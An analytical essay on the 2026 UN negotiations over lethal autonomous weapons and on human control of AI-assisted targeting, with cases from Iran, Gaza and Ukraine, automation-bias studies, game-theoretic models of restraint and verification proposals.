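China wanted the definition to refer to purpose, and on 31 August it proposed stating that these weapons are "designed to be used to kill people" and are capable of doing so. It also asked the GGE to delete the sentence that keeps weapons with preset targets within the definition, because that sentence might cover ordinary missiles. China said it wanted to avoid both a definition so narrow that it would leave loopholes and one so broad that it would hold back future technology.

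The phrase "designed to" would have let the drone's manufacturer say that it had designed the drone to destroy guns, not to kill people, even though the attack would kill the crew. Switzerland warned that the phrase moves attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. In den Bosch was also wary, recalling that another protocol to the convention uses similar language. India said this was the protocol on incendiary weapons, which covers weapons "primarily designed" for that purpose. It acknowledged that this wording had led to disputes, but considered "designed to" different and acceptable.

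China has favoured a narrow definition of autonomous weapons for years. In a 2018 position paper for the GGE, it listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human intervention through the entire task, nobody can terminate it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A ban with this scope would not cover the drone, because its timer stops it after two hours. This helps explain how China can call for new rules while its armed forces buy autonomous systems.

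Russia also wanted a narrower scope and proposed limiting the definition to weapons that engage a target by "causing death to a person". India, Israel, Japan and Greece supported the milder phrase "with lethal force". Denmark objected that IHL does not use lethality as a criterion for weapons, and Belgium worried that the phrase might exclude some cyber or less-than-lethal weapons. Several European delegations and Canada could accept "with force" alone.

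China and Russia wanted a definition based on purpose, but In den Bosch recorded that the GGE had considered such proposals and not adopted them, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". A weapon with the described capability counts even if its user only means to damage a building. This was one of the most useful results of the session, because a government cannot take a weapon out of the definition just by changing its official purpose. It may not be final, because the paragraph allows for later changes and for excluding certain types of weapon. China could therefore raise its definition again if negotiations begin.

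### What the final text keeps and what it lost

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the text, which was not yet public. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch summarised the text the following week for the committee preparing the November conference. The text contains the definition, affirms that IHL applies and sets out related prohibitions. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, describes how people exercise them, and lists measures for doing so. It also covers ways to reduce risk, such as ensuring that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, and ways to keep people responsible.

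Well before the last night, supporters of a treaty had lost several provisions they wanted. By 1 September, the draft no longer included the measure confining weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken existing obligations (United Nations, 2026). He suggested that future negotiations could return to the subject. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer of such weapons and their diversion to other users.

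The most important late change was the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Mexico welcomed the references to three of the four on the afternoon of 2 September, according to the session transcript, United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). On 3 September, in den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such terms as part of IHL, but he kept them because they mattered to many others, and added an explanation of what they required. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text contains none of the four. The text also omits the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, although Italy and India had both wanted to keep ethics in.

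These words would have mattered in practice. An officer can anticipate what the drone will do under jamming only if it behaves predictably, and an investigator can find out why it selected one vehicle over another only if it keeps records. In the philosophers' terms, it is hard to show that a system tracks human reasons if nobody can predict or explain its behaviour. The requirement that people can understand the weapon's effects partly meets these needs. But on 3 September in den Bosch had weakened that requirement too, on the grounds that understanding is difficult to ensure. States now have to make understanding possible, so a weapon could meet the requirement even if the officer using it never reads the manual.

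Human Rights Watch also criticises the text for replacing international law in general with IHL alone. The change may be slightly smaller than that, because In den Bosch described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict". The convention's preamble already contains this language, and the United States had proposed a similar form. Portugal had pointed out that human rights law also applies in armed conflict, so supporters could argue that some of it remains relevant. The wording is still a poor basis for the rules on police use outside war that Chile had hoped to include.

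Many of the cuts came at the end. Austria complained of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had proposed at the last minute. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, described the text as substantially diluted in its final hours. Late objections are especially powerful under the consensus rule, because the other delegations must accept them or leave without an agreement. Egypt had declared on 1 September that it would rather admit that more work was needed than agree to a text that no longer protected human judgment and control, but it did not block the report.

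Because the text is non-binding, the deletions do not make any weapon lawful. A drone whose effects nobody can anticipate may still violate the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. But the deletions do change the starting point for any treaty, because supporters would have to get the lost wording restored. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that the remaining references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards, and that the GGE's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The African states in the convention had argued on 31 August that the draft was a sufficient foundation for negotiating one.

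Turkey also stated for the record that the limit on changes to a weapon's parameters does not rule out autonomous functions that a person authorised in advance. The drone's functions fit that description almost exactly. The drone counts as an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25 because it searched for a type of vehicle and chose the one it hit. Yet its officer could cite the map boundary, the timer and the decision before launch as control and human judgment. Many of the governments that adopted the text would accept that answer, but Austria would not, because it rejects one-off authorisation.

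## What human control amounts to in combat

How much an officer controls an attack depends partly on what the software did, what people checked and how long they had. A treaty text cannot supply these facts, but the wars in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine provide some of them. The evidence is patchy, because most of it comes from unnamed officials and soldiers, from manufacturers or from the enemy, and no government has published full records of how its staff reviewed targets.

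### Maven in the Iran war

American forces planned much of their 2026 campaign against Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

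Maven is a decision-support system, and Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target (Defense One, 2026). The process traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, said that AI let planners do hours or days of work in seconds, but that people made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

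Officials told Bloomberg that before the war, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. These times are for assembling a list and don't measure how long anyone spent checking the targets on it. An army could use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

Accounts of what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven conflict. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer, says Claude does not directly create targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says it scans and summarises documents.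 The difference matters for human control because a lawyer who receives a finished justification may be more inclined to approve the strike than one who has to write it.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Bloomberg investigation. Some other counts exceed 170. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation say some staff knew within hours that the strike was American.

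The origin of the mistake is fairly well established. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards navy compound, and the American target database still listed it as military. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

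Maven's part in the error is less certain. The site was entered into Maven under its old classification and appeared in its output among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI because they expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected that. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

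Albergotti's sources, who are former military officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the analysts who built the target list. The sources argue that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images or search the internet for a school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center but had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it almost certainly targeted coordinates someone had supplied.

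This account is compatible with the later claim of over-reliance. People created the error, and others may have failed to look for it because they thought the software had already checked. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had caught some anomalies. That supports the view that AI could have helped, although nobody has said how many it caught or missed.

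Several human checks might have caught the mistake. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers would normally confirm that each target was legitimate, and they could ask for computer analysis of changes in the images. It is unclear whether anyone did so, or whether Centcom used an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and they usually included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. None took place partly because Hegseth had cut several of the teams by roughly 90% and partly because planners had not involved them. Centcom's own team had shrunk from ten people to one.

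The Pentagon began its full investigation in March. Lawmakers said in a CNN report carried by KEYT that a general from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held it since. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force their release. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

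In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the missiles had hit the building the Americans aimed at, so the strike was not a missed shot at the base next door. The experts considered the failure to update the database and verify the target reckless rather than negligent, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission is not a court, and the US State Department rejected its findings.

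### 86 seconds or 29 minutes

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that pace alone does not rule out careful review. One team examining 1,000 targets in turn over a day would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. Review could also have started before the strikes began.

| Review teams | Average time per target, 24 hours of review | Average time per target, 48 hours of review |
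|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2.4 hours |

These figures are based on the unrealistic assumptions that every team works around the clock and that each target needs only one review. The Pentagon has not said how many teams it had. Some targets had been on Centcom's lists for years, so lawyers may have examined them long before the war. The headline number therefore does not show how careful the review was.

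The pace later slowed. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 targets after one month, or about 430 a day. At that rate, twenty teams would have had a little over an hour for each target. But later targets may have needed more time, because planners probably knew about fewer of them before the war.

The calculation is more informative for the civilian-harm staff, because their numbers are public. If Centcom's former team of ten had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked 48 hours without a break, each target would have had about 29 minutes of one specialist's attention. The one person who remained would have had less than three minutes per target. Even if planners had asked that person to review every target, the reviews would have been superficial.

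More time would not necessarily have saved the school, either. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the Maven entry without learning anything new if the entry contained only the old classification and an old image. A five-minute internet search might have been enough. Reviewers need independent information and a reason to look for it, as well as enough time.

### Israel's target-generating systems in Gaza

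The evidence on review time in Gaza is more direct, because Israeli officers have described how long their reviews took, but it is also harder to verify. In *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these systems.

According to the officers, software called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Another program then alerted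 officers when a marked person entered the family home, where the army often bombed them.

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked did not belong to an armed group, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. A check on the target's sex would have caught almost none of these errors. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, rescue workers or people who had a militant's old phone. Most of them would have been male and so would have passed the check.

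The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes but disagree about what that person did beforehand, and no outsider has seen the records that could resolve this.

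Israel has acknowledged another system, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Before the war, the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new machine produced 100 a day. One team reviewing 100 targets in 24 hours would have about 14 minutes for each. That is much longer than 20 seconds, but it might not be enough to find out who was inside an apartment block.

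Spending only 20 seconds on each name was partly a choice, not just a result of time pressure. Reviewing each of Lavender's 37,000 names for half an hour would have taken 18,500 hours. A team of 100 analysts working 40 hours a week could have finished in less than five weeks, though an army in a hurry may refuse to wait that long.

### Drones that finish an attack when jammed

In Ukraine, software often takes over after a person has chosen the target. The pilot of a small attack drone sees a vehicle on video and marks it. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone follows the marked object and steers into it. At 90 kilometres an hour it covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. Nobody can call it off during those 20 seconds, but the situation also has little time to change.

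This kind of autonomy appears to help a great deal. In a study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare for the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar (2025) reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so units could use one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine. These estimates do not come from a controlled trial, and results will vary with the weather, the jamming and the drone. But even a much smaller gain would explain why both armies want the technology.

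Finding a target is harder for a machine than following one. Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The outlet also reports that Maven correctly identifies objects only about 60% of the time. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers from one American corps scored 84% on a similar task. These figures are a reason not to let a drone choose on its own among objects that look alike, though they don't apply directly to Minab, where a database had supplied the location of a building.

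Russia's V2U drone may select its own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence describes it as fully autonomous and says that wreckage contained an American Nvidia processor suitable for analysing video on board. The wreckage is good evidence of what the drone could do, but it does not show how often Russian crews let it choose targets, how long it searched or whether it hit what they expected. The account also comes from Russia's opponent in the war.

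Reports of "autonomous" strikes in Ukraine often leave out whether a person marked the target or the drone searched for its own. Someone who marks a vehicle for the drone to follow sees it seconds before impact, but a drone that searches on its own may strike an hour after the last human decision.

Having a person in control does not guarantee restraint. The Russian operators who reportedly hunted civilians with drones guided through fibre-optic cables had uninterrupted control of the drones.

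### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can make people accept a machine's errors. It can also keep them from checking for problems the machine has not flagged. Officials allege something similar about Centcom's staff, who expected Maven to warn them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

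Task difficulty, self-confidence and knowledge of AI all affected whether people switched. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make officers worse at supervising AI before further training improves them. But the participants were ordinary adults, and their mistakes had no consequences.

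*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which more than 500 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them from memory and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in more than half of the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. The task was deliberately uncertain, so participants probably changed their decisions more often than they would have with a clear video image.

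Professionals can also be misled by faulty AI advice. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained to use AI, a language model's advice on six medical cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The trial was small and medicine differs from targeting, but doctors and military analysts both have to judge plausible written recommendations under time pressure.

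None of these experiments shows that people do better without machines. Holbrook's robot gave random advice, unlike any system an army would knowingly buy, and Qazi's trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A reliable system could still improve results even if people trusted it too much. Suppose an analyst working alone is right 80% of the time and a machine is right 95% of the time. An analyst who always follows the machine makes a quarter as many mistakes. But this analyst won't catch the machine's errors, and the army may still count the analyst's approval as a check.

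Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes both when they trusted automated systems and when they misreported what those systems correctly showed. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq and killed three airmen, in part because crews trusted a system that had misidentified the planes. Better automation might have prevented this. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. They might have avoided the mistake if they had trusted the computer more.

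### What the public accepts

People living under these governments mostly accept military AI but have reservations about the most autonomous kind. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, and three involved lethal force.

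In every country, non-lethal uses were more popular than lethal ones, and the least popular was a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But average support for that system fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Support was higher for using AI to identify potential targets for air strikes, which is close to what Maven does.

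The best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was good for society. A one-point increase in perceived benefits was associated with a 0.45-point increase in support for military AI. Willingness to use military force was the next best predictor, at 0.17. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, but it clearly reduced support for the fully autonomous system. People who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rivals to use AI.

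Restraint advocates can cite the low ranking of autonomous killing in all nine countries Ipsos surveyed in January 2026, and innovation-first governments can cite the general acceptance of everything else. Both readings are fair, but the survey is weak evidence for either. It used only one example for each combination of lethality and autonomy, and it called the fully autonomous lethal one a "defense system", which probably made it sound more acceptable. The survey preceded the war in Iran, so the answers do not include any reaction to Minab. Respondents also were not told whether a reviewer would have 20 seconds or half an hour.

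Only about 5% of the variation in support in the survey was between countries, and the rest was among people within them. If publics in China, Germany and the United States differ so little, public opinion is unlikely to explain much of the gap between their governments' positions. However, the survey did not cover Russia, Israel, India or Turkey, whose governments are among the most wary of a treaty.

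### What the two sides infer, and what would decide between them

Restraint advocates infer from these cases that formal approval does not always give people real control. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. He added that design flaws in a system can cause outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence. On this view, a rule that only requires a person to approve each strike would not have protected the children in Minab.

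Supporters of faster adoption reply that people chose the wrong target and that well-tested automation could have caught the mistake. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also warned Albergotti of the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". These views are compatible, because militaries can add automated checks without reducing human review.

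The restraint side is right that human approval is not a sufficient safeguard. The Minab strike is strong evidence, whatever the unpublished report says about Maven, because people had several chances to notice the school and missed them. But removing the AI would not have corrected the database, as the innovation side rightly argues. Neither side can show from these cases whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less common overall, because nobody has published how many wrong targets were chosen with the software and how many would have been chosen without it.

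Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, whether a human or a machine made it. Armies that never assess the effects of their strikes cannot know whether their tools help. At one hour each, assessing the first month's 13,000 targets would take Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist more than six years of full-time work.

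Some useful data could be collected without another war. Software like Maven could record how long each reviewer spent on a target, which documents they opened and whether they consulted a source outside the system. These logs would replace calculated estimates of 86 seconds or 29 minutes with actual times, and would show whether reviewers searched for new information or only clicked through the information already in front of them.

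Approval rates would be less informative about how carefully reviewers check targets. If 980 of 1,000 recommended targets are valid, perfect reviewers approve 98% and careless ones may approve 100%, a difference that is easy to miss. Armies could learn more by secretly adding known errors to training exercises, such as a clinic that the database lists as a barracks. With 20 such errors among 1,000 targets, reviewers who catch 90% let two through, while those who catch half let ten through. A low catch rate would support the restraint advocates' claim about empty approval.

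To test the humanitarian case for military AI, an army could give planners old target files for which investigators now know the truth, and let a randomly chosen half of them use the AI. It could then compare how many civilian sites each group approved, how many valid targets each rejected and how long each took. A third group could work without AI but with the hours the software would have saved. If the AI group approved fewer civilian sites than both of the others, that would provide the evidence the humanitarian case has so far lacked.

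Drones need a separate record because there is often no time for review after the link fails. Armies could report how often drones hit the object their operator had marked and how often they hit something else, with separate figures for drones that chose their own targets. Both armies film many of these attacks, but jamming that cuts the operator's link can also cut the video, so some drones would have to store the data or transmit it another way.

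## Whether restraint leaves a state weaker

Better records would show what AI does for an army, but not what rival states plan to do. Much of the resistance to limits comes from fear of those rivals. At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026).

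The phrase is not in the speech that the Dutch government published, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (2026), in which Brekelmans said only that regulation "must be practical" and that "geopolitics matter". He also told Reuters that the speed of Russia and China made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. That policy is reasonable, but it doesn't fit a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival's behaviour never gives a state a reason to hold back.

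### Two games with different answers

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to field a new autonomous weapon or refrain. The illustrative numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each state, with A's payoff first.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B refrains | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by fielding the weapon and 3 by refraining. If B fields it, A gets 2 by fielding and 1 by refraining. Fielding is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore field the weapon and get 2, although each would get 3 if both refrained. Promising to refrain does not help, because each state gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

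Stag hunt:

| | B refrains | B fields |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A fields | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. If B refrains, A now does better by refraining too, so neither state has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if A expects B to field the weapon, A will field it as well, so restraint can last only if the states trust each other enough.

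The table also shows how much A must trust B for refraining to be the better choice. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is worth 1 + 3*p* to A on average and fielding the weapon is worth 2 + *p*, so refraining is better when *p* is above one half. At 40% confidence A would field the weapon (2.4 against 2.2), and at 70% it would refrain (3.1 against 2.7).

The games differ in whether a state would rather be the only one with the weapon or live in a world where nobody has it. Being the only one is more attractive if the weapon wins battles. Shared dangers, such as accidental escalation or the weapon's spread to armed groups, favour a world without it.

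A state that expects to win an open race may prefer both sides fielding AI weapons to both holding back, which game theorists call deadlock. Inspections would not persuade such a state to stop. After a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump was talking about AI in general, but the same reasoning could apply to weapons.

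A state that is behind can also prefer the race if it expects to catch up. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an analysis by the commentator Jin, who argues that China is catching up quickly and wants room to develop military AI independently. Jin also thinks both powers feared that adversaries would "free-ride" on rules that nobody could verify, and calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma. Verification would solve the free-riding problem, but it would not persuade a government that wants the race.

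American and Russian behaviour in Geneva looks more like deadlock than a prisoner's dilemma. In September both governments objected mostly to legal standards and to outsiders judging a commander's decisions, rather than to the risk that others would cheat. Governments in a prisoner's dilemma fear cheating, so they would have more reason to ask for inspections.

Some limits benefit the state that adopts them. An army that tests its targeting software is less likely to bomb its own soldiers or waste missiles on empty buildings, whatever its rivals do. Many commitments in the A Coruña document are of this kind, so the prisoner's dilemma is a poor reason to reject them. They take time, which is the main American objection.

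### Repetition, detection and the size of the advantage

States deal with each other for decades, so they can respond to cheating. Suppose each state in the prisoner's dilemma refrains until the other fields the weapon, and then fields it permanently. A state that cheats gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3).

Whether a government gains by cheating on the agreement depends on how much it cares about the future. Suppose cheating gains it one point this year and loses it one point in every later year. If a point next year is worth a fraction *d* of a point this year, the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …, or *d*/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings no net gain if this sum is at least 1, which requires *d* to be at least 0.5. A government that values next year at least half as much as this year will therefore keep the agreement.

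A larger advantage makes restraint harder. If fielding the weapon alone were worth 6 instead of 4, the cheat would gain three points in the first year, and *d* would have to be at least 0.75. So does slow detection. With the original payoffs, a cheat who goes unnoticed for three years gains a point each year, and *d* must be about 0.79 or more. With both the larger advantage and three-year detection, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

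A government that expects to be invaded next year has a low *d*, because a reputation for restraint is of little use to a state that has lost a war. If a lead in AI were decisive, as the defenders of acceleration in the Belfer Center's debate feared, a state that fell behind might never get the chance to respond. The war in Ukraine suggests that leads in drones are usually temporary, because each army copies what works for the other. But even a lead of a few months can matter a lot during a war.

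Verification helps in both games, for different reasons. In the stag hunt, it can raise a state's confidence in the other side's restraint above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, it shortens the time a state can benefit from cheating, but only if the other side responds when it detects the cheating.

### Checking a weapon that software can change

Inspectors can count missile silos from space, but they cannot see whether a drone needs its operator's permission to attack. Lawfare notes that a remotely controlled system and an autonomous one could be physically identical and differ only in their control software. ICRAC (2018), a campaign group of scientists and other experts, notes that some drones can already find, track and prioritise targets but wait for a person's "go" signal. Making them fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

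Inspectors could in principle read the software. But as FlightGlobal reported, it is difficult to share the code without revealing technical secrets, and an army can update it instantly. Inspectors would therefore learn little about what the drone runs the next day. A buyer could also import a legal drone and then modify it.

The easiest rule to verify would be a much broader ban on all armed vehicles without a crew. ICRAC observes that inspectors could readily check such a ban, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. But it would cover the remotely piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on, so countries that are at war or fear one would be very unlikely to accept it. A narrower ban would restrict armies less but would be harder to check.

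One compromise is to make the hardware difficult to convert to autonomous use. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a proposal to build remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that software alone could not fire them. Inspectors could check this on a sample of drones without reading any code. The design would work better for a drone that launches missiles than for one that explodes on impact, because the processor only has to steer the second kind into its target. Designers would have to separate the processor from the steering too, and then the drone could no longer finish an attack when jammed. That ability appears to have made Ukrainian drones much more likely to hit their targets.

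Controls on computer chips are another substitute. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor. It also notes that denying a state new technology does not affect how it uses the technology it already has. The American processor reportedly found in Russia's V2U drone suggests that some chips also get past these controls.

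Kallenborn (2025), a researcher at King's College London, proposes checking compliance after an attack, drawing on the forensic study of crashed drones. Wreckage can reveal the processor, the cameras and sometimes the stored software. Radio records might show that a drone changed targets after it lost its link. A state could also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of its approved software with a neutral body. Investigators could then check whether recovered software matched the fingerprint, without having read the code beforehand.

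Checks made after a weapon is used do not prevent the first violation. Some attacks leave little to examine, and the army that holds the battlefield also controls the evidence. Still, these checks can support restraint when states face each other repeatedly, if the checks are fast enough and governments act on them. They would probably be better at exposing routine use of a banned weapon than a secret stockpile kept for a major war.

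The use of decision-support software is even harder to verify, because a missile leaves the same crater whether the human review before firing was careful or a 20-second glance. Outsiders would need the army's own records to tell the difference.

### Lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

Earlier treaties show that restraint can last without strict verification. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, yet it has held for three decades, and its members include the United States, Russia and China.

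But states gave up little by accepting this ban. It covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep laser range-finders and develop lasers that damage sensors. An army that can already shoot enemy soldiers gains little from being able to blind them. In the terms of the tables, being the only state to field the weapon was worth less than a world without it.

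Autonomous weapons are likely to be more useful than blinding lasers. The GGE's capability-based definition also makes it harder for armies to keep a useful technology by changing its official purpose.

The landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster-munition convention of 2008 were more demanding, because many armies stockpiled these weapons and planned to use them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Most members have kept their commitments, but several of Russia's neighbours have withdrawn. Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* mentions such withdrawals, along with threats to resume nuclear testing, among the concerns at the General Assembly's disarmament committee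 in 2025.

These governments had concluded that restraint alone was leaving them weaker. Russia was using mines extensively in Ukraine, and its neighbours wanted mines to slow a possible invasion. Yet Russia had never been in the treaty, and Finland knew this when it joined in 2012 and stayed for more than a decade. The governments' view changed because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised the perceived risk of war, which made mines more valuable and distant benefits less important.

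Norway also borders Russia but said in 2025 that it would stay in the landmine treaty, so sharing that border did not by itself determine whether a state left. Finland endorsed the A Coruña document soon after leaving the treaty, while the other four countries that left are not on the Spanish list of endorsers. A threatened state may accept political commitments about how it uses a weapon even as it rejects a ban.

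Both treaties require six months' notice of withdrawal, and a member that is at war when the notice expires must wait until the war ends. This stops a government from signing in peacetime and leaving as soon as restraint puts it at a disadvantage. It may also discourage threatened states from joining. Ukraine could not legally withdraw during the war, so in 2025 it announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension.

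How much a ban on autonomous weapons would weaken a state depends on what the ban covers. Under the ICRC's proposals, a drone could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had marked, so armies would keep the kind of autonomy with the best evidence of military value. They would lose drones that hunt for people by themselves, but there is little public evidence about how well those work. Such a ban might leave a state only slightly weaker than a rival that ignored it. If drones that hunt for people became reliable and cheap, though, the states near Russia would probably be among the first to reconsider the ban.

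### Why nuclear launch decisions are an easier case

The limit closest to general acceptance concerns nuclear weapons. According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024. The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). The two governments had made little progress on either nuclear arms or AI. Their nuclear talks had stalled, and their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva that May, were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions.

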